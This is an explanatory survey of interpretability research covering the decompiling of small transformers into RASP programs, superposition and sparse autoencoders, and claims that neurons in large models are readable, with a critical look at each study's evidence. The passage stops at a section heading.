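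One of the tasks is a short-range version of parity: report whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With its variables renamed, the core of the extracted program is:

```
now   = current bit
prev  = previous bit
prev2 = previous bit
m     = 3.57*(prev - 0.41)*(now - 0.41) - 0.61
out   = -0.56*m + 0.17*now + 0.10*prev2 + 0.07*prev
```

The first line reads the input. The second and third come from two attention heads, which both learned to fetch the previous bit, so one of them is redundant. The fourth line comes from an MLP unit and is the only place where the two bits are multiplied. The last line is the output layer, which mixes the four variables. If both bits are 1, m is 0.63 and the output is −0.01. If only the current bit is 1, m is −1.47 and the output is 0.995. Both outputs round to the correct answer.

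Few people would recognise parity in those lines. The researchers used standard algebra software to multiply everything out and round the coefficients, which gave the much clearer now + prev − 2 × now × prev. The raw program already meets most of the tests for source code, because it is faithful, complete, short and runnable, but it needed this simplification before a person would call it an explanation.

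Zhang and colleagues also changed which program the network learned. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally used MLP units. When they removed those units, it learned to point an attention head at the larger number and copy it. In a task based on a spring, the network normally computed each position from the two before it. When they hid those two, it learned a mathematically equivalent formula based on the position three steps back. As with the Clock and the Pizza, correct outputs aren't enough to tell which program the network learned.

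Larger networks learned the same tasks but produced longer programs, because several parts learned to do the same job. With four layers, the programs for three of the tasks had 78, 85 and 96 lines. A mild training penalty on the output weights reduced them to 22, 42 and 34 lines. Training choices that hardly affect a network's performance can therefore affect how readable its program is.

The restrictions make some computations harder. An attention head that copies one number can't average over a long text, and a unit with two inputs can't combine many values at once. Zhang and colleagues say that some computations would need more layers as the input gets longer. They present the design as a controlled setting for studying extraction, and nobody has shown that it could support a competitive language model.

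### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) used standard methods to train small transformers with the same design as GPT-2, then extracted programs from them in their own version of RASP.

They begin with a translation that is exact if a simpler, linear operation can replace the model's rescaling steps. Everything in the residual stream comes from a token, a position or the output of an MLP layer, and may then have passed through one or more attention heads. The translation gives each such route its own variable, expressed where possible in terms of tokens or positions rather than the stream's arbitrary coordinates. For example, how strongly a head attends from one token to another becomes a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Rotating the residual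 stream would change the model's weights but not this table, so the table's entries have a fixed meaning.

The result is faithful and complete, but it becomes too long to read as layers are added, because each layer multiplies the number of routes. A network with four heads becomes 56 lines if it has one layer and 16,201,616 lines if it has four.

Most of those lines do not matter. The next step attaches an adjustable gate to each part of the program and trains the gates to shut off as much as possible without changing the model's predictions. The software prunes large groups of lines first and then unfolds what is left, so it never has to write out the full program. It then tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple named rules, such as "the key equals the query", and the MLP layers with simple named functions. Where no rule fits, it looks for a table with few entries,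 all whole numbers. A person has to inspect whatever still has no name.

One of the extracted programs copies a string in which no token repeats. In simplified notation, it is:

```
s1    = select(key=position, query=position, key == query - 1)
prev  = aggregate(s1, token)
s2    = select(key=prev, query=token, key == query)
next  = aggregate(s2, token)
score = next
output = softmax(score + bias)
```

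Suppose the model has to copy "c a t" and has written "c a" so far, so the current token is the second "a". For every position, the first line selects the position before it, and the second stores the token found there as `prev`. The position of "t" now holds "a". The third line finds a position whose stored token matches the current token, which here is the position of "t". The fourth line fetches the token at that position, "t", and the fifth gives it a high score. In the last line, softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The bias favours the end-of-text marker, which gets the highest probability only if no other token has a high score. A special rule starts the copying, because at that point there is no current letter to match.

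Researchers already knew this mechanism as an induction head and had predicted that transformers would copy this way. The software recovered it although nobody had programmed it to search for induction heads.

Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep. It averages over all the tokens so far, which gives it the shares of opening and closing brackets but not their numbers. To decide whether another bracket may open, it needs the actual depth, which it gets from the marker at the start of the text. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share equals that of a single bracket. Another bracket may open if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share.

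The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested whether they still worked on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program made all the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of random inputs. The results depended heavily on whether the network had coped with the longer inputs:

| Type of task | Longer inputs handled? | Tasks | Decompiled |
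|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

That makes 17 of 28 tasks. The rate for networks in general is probably lower, because the researchers trained several networks for each task and kept the one that handled longer inputs best.

They expected this pattern. An earlier conjecture holds that a transformer will handle longer inputs if the task has a short RASP program, and their results are the most direct evidence yet that such networks contain one. They argue that a network which fails on longer inputs relies on rules of thumb, so there is no short program to extract, and failing to find one is a discovery about the network. That is reasonable, and they did find that some of these networks could be decompiled if the program only had to match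 on the training lengths. But it doesn't much help someone who wants to read a network because it may have learned the wrong thing. Handling longer inputs isn't sufficient either, since for five formal languages a network that did so still could not be decompiled. With brackets, the method worked at maximum depths of two, four and twelve, but it failed at three because the simplified rescaling changed the model's behaviour too much.

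The successes have gaps too. A 90% match allows the program to disagree with the model on one input in ten, which is far too loose for finding rare behaviour. The program for sorting numbers also contains a step for which the software found no named function. The researchers inferred from its output on twelve sample inputs that it picks the largest entry in a list. They are probably right, but the evidence is of the same kind as a neuron's top examples, and that line of the program still stands for a piece of neural network.

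### Why the methods stop at small models

The largest ordinary transformer that any of these studies decompiled had four layers with four heads each. Its task was to find the most frequent character in a string. The decompiled program shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three, which count the characters, use the counts as scores, and turn the scores into a prediction. At the largest width the researchers tried, a network of that shape has about three million weights in its layers. Large language models have thousands of times as many, and the larger ones have a hundred thousand times as many or more.

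Some of the obstacles are practical. An exact translation of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 12 heads, would have about 6 × 10³² lines by the team's counting formula. Pruning in stages avoids writing out every line, but nobody has shown that it works at that scale. A table of how every token attends to every other would have 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The method also assumes an older way of encoding positions than most current models use. The rescaling steps may be less of a problem, since other researchers have fine-tuned trained language models to work without them with little loss of performance.

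The deeper obstacle is that a language model may not have a short program. The program for finding the most frequent character needed only three lines because the task is simple enough to describe in three lines. A language model has learned grammar, facts about the world and many smaller patterns, and Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could express all of that. They think it more likely that a language model contains small programs for particular jobs. Copying is a good candidate, because researchers have found induction heads in real language models, but the team has not yet tried to extract such a program from one.

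## Can a large model be split into readable features?

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that neurons with one clear meaning seemed to be rare in large language models, which would make neurons poor candidates for a readable program's variables. They suspected the cause was superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. If they were right, the variables are directions that each combine many neurons, and researchers have to find those directions before they can read anything. Some researchers now think superposition was the wrong explanation, but it shaped several years of work.

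### How five features fit into two dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions that are all exactly perpendicular. If the angles only have to be close to 90°, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. In 1,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 0.03, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

If a network stores each feature as one of these directions, then whenever one feature is active, all the others seem to be active at about 3% of its strength. This interference does little harm when one feature is active, but with 1,000 active at once it would be about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore needs features to be sparse, meaning each is inactive most of the time. That is plausible for language, since very few tokens refer to any particular person.

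Elhage and colleagues tested this with a tiny network that compresses five numbers into two and then tries to recover all five:

```
h  = W x
x' = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)
```

The five entries of x are the features. Each column of W is one feature's direction in the two-dimensional space. Training reduces the squared error of each recovered feature, weighted by that feature's importance. The researchers made each feature zero with a fixed probability and otherwise gave it a random value between 0 and 1.

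When the features were never zero, the network represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Opposite pairs work because of the ReLU. If one feature in a pair has the value 1, the network computes −1 for the other, and the ReLU turns that into 0. The network makes a mistake only if both are active. Without the ReLU, the −1 would be an error every time, and storing more features than dimensions would never be worthwhile.

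In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart (cosine 0.31) and the others are 144° apart (cosine −0.81). With directions of length 1 and no bias, the network recovers these values:

| Active features (value 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is nearly right. Its two false readings are 0.31, and the trained network reduces them with a slightly negative bias. The last row is badly wrong, because features 1 and 3 together produce the same vector as feature 2 at 0.62. But when each feature is zero 90% of the time, two or more are active on only 8% of inputs. When each is zero 80% of the time, that rises to 26%, which helps explain why the network then stores fewer features.

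Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. They divided the squared length of the feature's vector by the sum of the squared projections of all the features' vectors, including its own, onto its direction. In the pentagon, each feature gets 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5 of a dimension, so the five features share two dimensions equally. In an opposite pair, each feature gets 1/2.

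The experiment shows that training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far this applies to real networks. The toy features were mostly independent, while those in language often occur together or exclude each other. When the researchers made toy features exclude each other, the network tended to store them in opposite directions. Bricken and colleagues later found a neuron in a small language model that responded to several non-English languages, which fits this pattern because a text is rarely in two languages.

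### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. It processes each activation vector x in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. This gives an activation fᵢ for each feature in a long list, and most of these should be zero.
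2. The decoder has a direction dᵢ for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results, plus a bias, to get a reconstruction x̂.
3. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, with strength λ. Multiplying each activation by the length of its direction dᵢ stops the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long. Researchers call the list of directions a dictionary.

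If the dictionary contains the five pentagon directions, the autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct the vector in the last row of the table, (0.19, 0.59), using either feature 2 at 0.62 or features 1 and 3 at 1 each. The penalty is 0.62λ for feature 2 alone and 2λ for features 1 and 3 together, so training favours feature 2. If the model had actually stored features 1 and 3, the autoencoder would be wrong, and we could not tell this from its loss.

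The penalty also makes activations too small. For a vector of length 1 along a single feature's direction, the loss at activation f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weaker method for finding sparse features than others available, because a stronger one might recover features that the model itself cannot use. Their method, a sparse autoencoder, is similar to an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating features.

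### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues applied this method to their one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and mainly studied one with 4,096 features. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron responds in the same way. The researchers found a matching feature in a second transformer trained from different random weights, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

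They chose that feature because it was easy to check. To judge more typical ones, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest. The researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, while a 0 meant that he couldn't guess what the feature or neuron represented. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. One person's scores for 162 items are limited evidence, but the gap is large, and features also did better in automated tests with the language model Claude.

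A year later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

Some features were abstract. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to text about the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responded to many kinds of programming errors but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. In a random sample of features, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

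The researchers tested whether the features affect the model's behavior by holding some of them at artificial values, which they call steering. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the error feature high on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set that feature low on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

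This is good evidence that these features do roughly what their labels suggest, but much weaker evidence that the dictionary describes the model. The researchers split the residual stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, changed one feature in the reconstruction, and then added the error back. Whatever the dictionary had missed was therefore still in the model during steering.

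### What the dictionaries leave out

Researchers sometimes call the part of a model's activations that a dictionary does not explain "dark matter". Templeton and colleagues report that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was unexplained.

Unexplained variance could be unimportant noise, so a more direct test replaces the activations with the reconstruction and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Bricken and colleagues did this for their small transformer. On a scale where 0% means switching off the MLP layer and 100% means leaving it alone, their main dictionary scored 79%. Their largest, with 131,072 features, reached 94.5%. But that autoencoder has about 134 million weights and describes a layer of only 512 neurons. They warned that each further gain may need more features than the last, since many features are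 rare.

Templeton and colleagues also found that even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training data. They estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million, because 65% of its features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

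A concept without its own feature may still be represented by several features together. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. Even so, Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contained. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

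Dictionaries of different sizes also divide the same model differently. In Bricken and colleagues' small transformer, the 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next larger one and eleven in the largest.

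The loss function encourages this splitting. Suppose a dictionary replaces its base64 feature with one for letters and one for digits, both with the original direction. Only one of them is active at a time, so the reconstruction and the penalty stay the same. If the best directions for letters and digits differ even slightly, the split improves the reconstruction. A larger dictionary will therefore tend to split features, whether or not the model uses the resulting features as separate variables.

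Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model has a set of true features and that smaller dictionaries summarise it. The third base64 feature supports this view, since it picked out a real difference that the researchers had not been looking for. But finer dictionaries merge some features while splitting others, so they aren't just more detailed versions of the same list. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies the underlying problem, which is that nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare a dictionary with.

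### Are the features useful?

Without such a list, researchers can at least check whether the features help with a practical task. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported comparing sparse autoencoders with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts. A linear probe uses labelled examples to learn a single direction for one chosen property. The team wanted a detector that still worked on prompts unlike its training data, a goal that should favour features that capture a general concept. The probes did better and needed little compute. Because of this and related work, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

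*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. The autoencoders initially looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods could get similar results. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that early advantages repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a good alternative. The negative result is more convincing because they had wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform the other methods.

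Steering had been the most famous success of sparse autoencoders, but Templeton and colleagues had not rigorously compared them with other steering methods. *AxBench* (2025) did, and found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. No method that edits a model's activations did better than asking for the desired concept in the prompt.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that the benchmark had underrated sparse autoencoders. When they used a supervised procedure to choose and label the features, steering came close to the benchmark's reference method, a low-compute form of fine-tuning called LoRA. Apparently the autoencoders had already learned many useful features, and the earlier results were partly due to how researchers picked them. But the main attraction of a sparse autoencoder is that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for, and a supervised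 procedure loses some of that advantage.

The defenders' best argument is that these tests mostly measure how well a method handles concepts chosen in advance. A probe can find harmful intent only if someone thinks to look for it and has labelled examples. An auditor who does not know what a model has learned needs a list of candidates, which a dictionary provides. Templeton and colleagues also found that directions made from a few labelled examples were hard to interpret and usually failed at steering, even where dictionary features worked. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may be useful for other tasks. Still, losing to simple methods is a bad sign for a technique that is supposed to recover the model's own variables, since those variables should be useful for almost any task.

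### Features in untrained networks

A dictionary could also be full of readable features that reveal little about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by training sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights.

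The researchers used an automated test to judge 100 random features from each autoencoder. A language model read examples of text that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. The language model then read other texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked. As a control, they fed a trained model random vectors in place of its token embeddings, with a new vector each time a token appeared.

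The control scored close to chance, as expected. In many settings, though, the features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the largest. A high average score on this test is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

The two sets of features still differed. In random networks, most features fired on only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as you would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues suggest that language has a sparse structure, which even a random network may preserve.

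Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling their small transformer's weights. They also found many single-token features but could make little sense of the others. Their better answer to the objection is that an autoencoder is trained only on activations, with no information about how the rest of the model uses them. If turning on an Arabic feature makes Arabic text more likely, that effect must come from the model. This defence applies to features that somebody has tested by intervention, which are very few in dictionaries with millions of features.

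### When a concept is a curve

Sparse autoencoders also assume that each feature is a straight line, with a fixed direction and a varying amount. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* argues that this is often wrong. In language models, for example, the months of the year form a loop, with January next to December.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a loop, but its sparsity penalty encourages it to represent the loop as separate points. For example, on a circle of radius 1, a dictionary with three directions, at 0°, 120° and 240°, reconstructs the point at 60° by setting the first two features to 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A feature pointing directly at 60° would reduce the penalty to λ. If the loop represents the months of the year, a dictionary with enough features will tend to have a separate one for each month, and the list of features won't show that the months form a cycle.

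Goodfire's example from a real model is a curve of words that rhyme to varying degrees with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The 23 sparse autoencoder features that reconstruct it have labels such as words beginning with "Hor", the token "Horde" in gaming contexts, and the sides of triangles, and none of the labels is about rhyme.

The shape of a concept also affects steering. Goodfire trained a small network to predict images of a car in a valley and found that the car's position lay along a curve in the network's activations. Moving the activations along the curve moved the car smoothly over the hills. Moving them in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images or made the car jump.

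*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes an alternative to single directions. The method groups directions into blocks and limits how many blocks can be active at once. The limit doesn't apply to directions within an active block, so one block can represent a whole loop. On artificial data made by adding curved shapes together, the method recovered the shapes much better than a standard sparse autoencoder did.

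The new method was also applied to InceptionV1, the image network with the curve detectors. Sparse autoencoder features divide up the angles of curves much as those neurons do, but the new method found one block that covers all the angles. The curve detectors, which are the field's best-documented neurons, may therefore be fragments of a larger variable. Part of the block responds equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180°, which explains why some of the network's neurons do too.

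In DINOv3, a more recent vision model, Fel and colleagues examined 32,000 concepts and found that most used between two and four dimensions, although each block had room for 16. This is encouraging because such small blocks should be fairly easy to inspect. But searching for blocks may make finding them more likely, and the result may not hold for language models. Goodfire still considers sparse autoencoders valuable for breaking a model into features at scale, and some of its earlier work regrouped the fragments afterwards.

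If concepts are often curved, a readable description will need fewer variables, but each will have to record more than how strongly a concept is present. A single variable for the month could hold an angle, which would replace twelve separate features and show which months are neighbours. The choice of variables also matters for finding algorithms. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the modular addition network's method because they described each number by a sine and a cosine. With a dictionary that had a separate feature for each number, the network would have looked like a table of 12,769 sums.

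## Are a large model's neurons readable as they stand?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they thought neurons were too tangled to read directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are much less tangled than researchers had thought. He had helped persuade the field that they were tangled when he co-wrote *Zoom In*. He now proposes that a network's own neurons are its readable building blocks, so researchers can study them without first training a second network to stand in for them. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

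Some readers were much less cautious. thezvi quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who wrote that this might be one of the most important days in deep learning history. In a longer article for Hyperdimensional, Ball allowed that Cammarata may be wrong about the finding or about what it means. The evidence for the finding is now fairly good, at least for strongly firing neurons, but it is much less clear that the finding brings readable source code within reach.

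### What cats and cars have in common

Cammarata re-examined 4e:55, the InceptionV1 neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks both have a V-shaped outline, and says he saw this almost as soon as he asked what one thing the pictures might show. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

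Calling 4e:55 a V-shape detector is better than calling it a cat-and-car detector because it covers more cases, such as the neuron's response to pool tables. But Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. "V shape" alone is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't tell us how strongly the neuron fires for a cat compared with a pool table, and the next layer uses that number.

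He reports finding more than a hundred similar neurons in InceptionV1, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. When he is stuck on a neuron, he asks himself how he would describe it without using groups of nouns.

*Zoom In* took its evidence for superposition from a different circuit, the car detector whose signal spreads over several dog neurons. Spreading the signal this way stores the car feature only if a later layer recovers it, and Cammarata now says that no later neuron does. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example. The field therefore had less evidence for superposition in real networks than many people assumed. Superposition could still occur elsewhere, since the toy models of Elhage and colleagues show that training can produce it.

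### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it first responded to, and then to things related to those. One neuron responded at first to "iy" and later to "diy" as well. Eventually it also responded to "do it yourself", although that phrase has no "iy" in it. Someone who saw only its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

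In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier language model that seemed to respond to unrelated things. It fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses in base64 and on some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

Superposition and recursive generalization predict different mixtures within a neuron. If superposition is the cause, many pairings would work about equally well, so the actual ones should be largely accidental. Recursive generalization instead implies that the network puts two things in one neuron because it treats them as similar. A chain of small steps should then connect them, and copies of the network saved during training should show those steps in order. Cammarata says this holds everywhere he has looked. Training the same network from several random starting points would be another good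 test, because accidental pairings should change between runs, while related ones should often recur.

The theory's weakness is that an ingenious person can find a link between almost any two things. Experts had looked at 4e:55 for years without seeing a V shape. They may have been careless, or it may be that enough searching will turn up a theme for any set of pictures. A plausible theme is therefore weak evidence until someone uses it to predict what else will activate the neuron.

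### InceptionV1, trained again

When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has now retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements originally developed to help deep layers learn. He considers 99–100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer easily interpretable, and the rest of the network broadly legible.

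This is the most persuasive experiment in the essay. If the last layer had been unreadable because it had too few neurons for all its features, a better architecture with the same number of neurons should not have made it readable. Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that small networks have neurons for broader concepts, instead of the greater superposition that having fewer neurons should cause. A small network may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars.

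This result calls for some caution, because "easily interpretable" is a judgement and Cammarata had spent thousands of hours on this network. He has put the retrained version online so that others can check it. InceptionV1 also sorts photographs into about a thousand named categories, which gives its last layer an obvious set of concepts to use, whereas a language model has no such list.

The result also depends on the architecture. When Cammarata retrained the original design, the deep layers were messy again, although he says the least legible neurons were starting to respond to reasonable, related features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another early image network, explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than explanations based on principal components, which are directions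 chosen to capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is an old design too, but then "already clean" applies only to some networks, and researchers will have to check each new design.

### Did readability rise from 1.7% to 90%?

From preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2–4% or so. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

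In 2023, an automated project that he had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. It is tempting to conclude that readability has risen from 1.7% to 90% in three years. As thezvi points out, the two figures are not like for like:

| | 2023 project | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What the researchers counted | Neurons | Neuron poles |
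| Tools | Language models of 2023 | Current models and better tools |
| Standard | A written description predicts the neuron's activations well | The pole has one main job, with related offshoots allowed |

Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately can give a higher share with one job than counting whole neurons. For example, a neuron whose activation is positive on recipes and negative on legal disclaimers is polysemantic, but each of its poles has one job. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and many of those still have two jobs in total. Counting poles is reasonable for gated neurons, but the result isn't comparable with a count of neurons.

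Hindustan Times reports a much closer comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Since the model is the same, the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools and a different standard. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. A neuron can have one recognisable theme and still fire in ways that a description of the theme doesn't predict. Rerunning the 2023 test on the same neurons with today's language models would show how much of the rise comes from better tools alone.

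Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is flexible. Including weaker activations tends to add related meanings. One neuron in Qwen3-32B responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When this second neuron seemed to be doing something unrelated, it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the team's tool had missed because it only looked at the preceding text. In the small sets he has examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that nearer 97% of strong activations are not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score is very important, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

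The 2–4% that Cammarata doesn't yet understand would still be a lot of poles in a large model. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron, and 2–4% of those is about 65,000 to 130,000.

### Testing the neurons of a newer model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) replaced many of these judgements with measurements. Its five authors, including Cammarata, are all at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The MLP layers of such a model consist of many small groups of neurons, called experts. For each token, a part of the network called the router chooses a few experts to run. This model also has a shared expert, which runs on every token.

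The team first tested whether weak activations matter. In each layer, the experts that the router chooses have 4,096 neurons between them. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This matters because descriptions of neurons usually cover only strong activations. If the model had relied mainly on the weak ones, even accurate descriptions would have missed most of what the neurons do.

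The loss is an average, however, and an average can hide large errors. Suppose the loss is normally 2 per token, so that a rise of 2.9% adds 0.058. The model could be giving every correct token a probability about 6% lower than before, or it could be leaving 99 tokens in 100 unaffected and making the remaining one about 330 times less likely. The difference matters a lot to someone looking for rare behaviour. The researchers also left the shared expert switched on throughout.

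Next, they counted each neuron's functions. They traced which earlier neurons drove a strong activation and how that activation affected later neurons, then grouped these small circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that carried nearly all the causal effect, and the rest had only a few. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Grouping activations by what the model does with them is better than grouping them by how similar the texts look. If later neurons use "diy" and "do it yourself" in the same way, the two belong together even though they look different. But the researchers still have to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as the same mode, and a stricter rule would give more modes. Rare modes are also easy to miss. A mode that appears once in a billion tokens will probably be absent from a sample of a few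 million, and even if the researchers find it, its average effect will be tiny.

A low count of modes is also hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the same analysis run on random directions, which combine many neurons in arbitrary proportions. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, the low count would reflect the method or the text rather than anything special about neurons. This is a serious possibility, because Heap and colleagues found readable features in random networks. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines for their mode counts but not for their headline figures on descriptions. Those figures can therefore show that neurons are describable, but not that they are easier to describe than other directions.

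### Can a description stand in for a neuron?

Tigges and colleagues had AI research agents write the descriptions. The agents ran experiments on each neuron and then summarised in ordinary language what it does. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a language model read a description of the neuron and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the non-firing passages were random text. That is a fairly easy test, because few random passages are about anything close to Colorado, so even a description as loose as "western US states" might do well. Passages about Utah, or about Colorado in a context where the neuron doesn't fire, would be a harder test.

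A detector with 95% accuracy can be nearly useless for finding rare events. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of every 1,000, and the detector is wrong about 5% of the passages where the neuron fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the detector would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but it would also flag about 5,000 where it doesn't.

The simulation test is much stricter. A language model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers put those predictions into the network in place of the real values. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73% of the ablation damage that the best possible replacement could undo. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008, the description would undo about 0.006.

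This is close to what *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* called for, and 73% is a good result for a few sentences of English, but a programmer would not accept a replacement function that recovered only three-quarters of the original's effect. The test also covers only one neuron at a time, and only its strong activations. If descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, mistakes in early layers would change the inputs to later ones, and we can't predict the total error from the single-neuron figure.

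Finally, the agents used their descriptions to write new text that should activate a neuron as strongly as possible. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. A wrong description would be unlikely to produce such text, so the agents had evidently identified something that activates these neurons. But the neurons may also have other triggers that the agents didn't think to write about.

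Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They generally find that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. Most of a neuron's influence comes from the highest 3% and lowest 3% of its activations.

### What a neuron adds to the output

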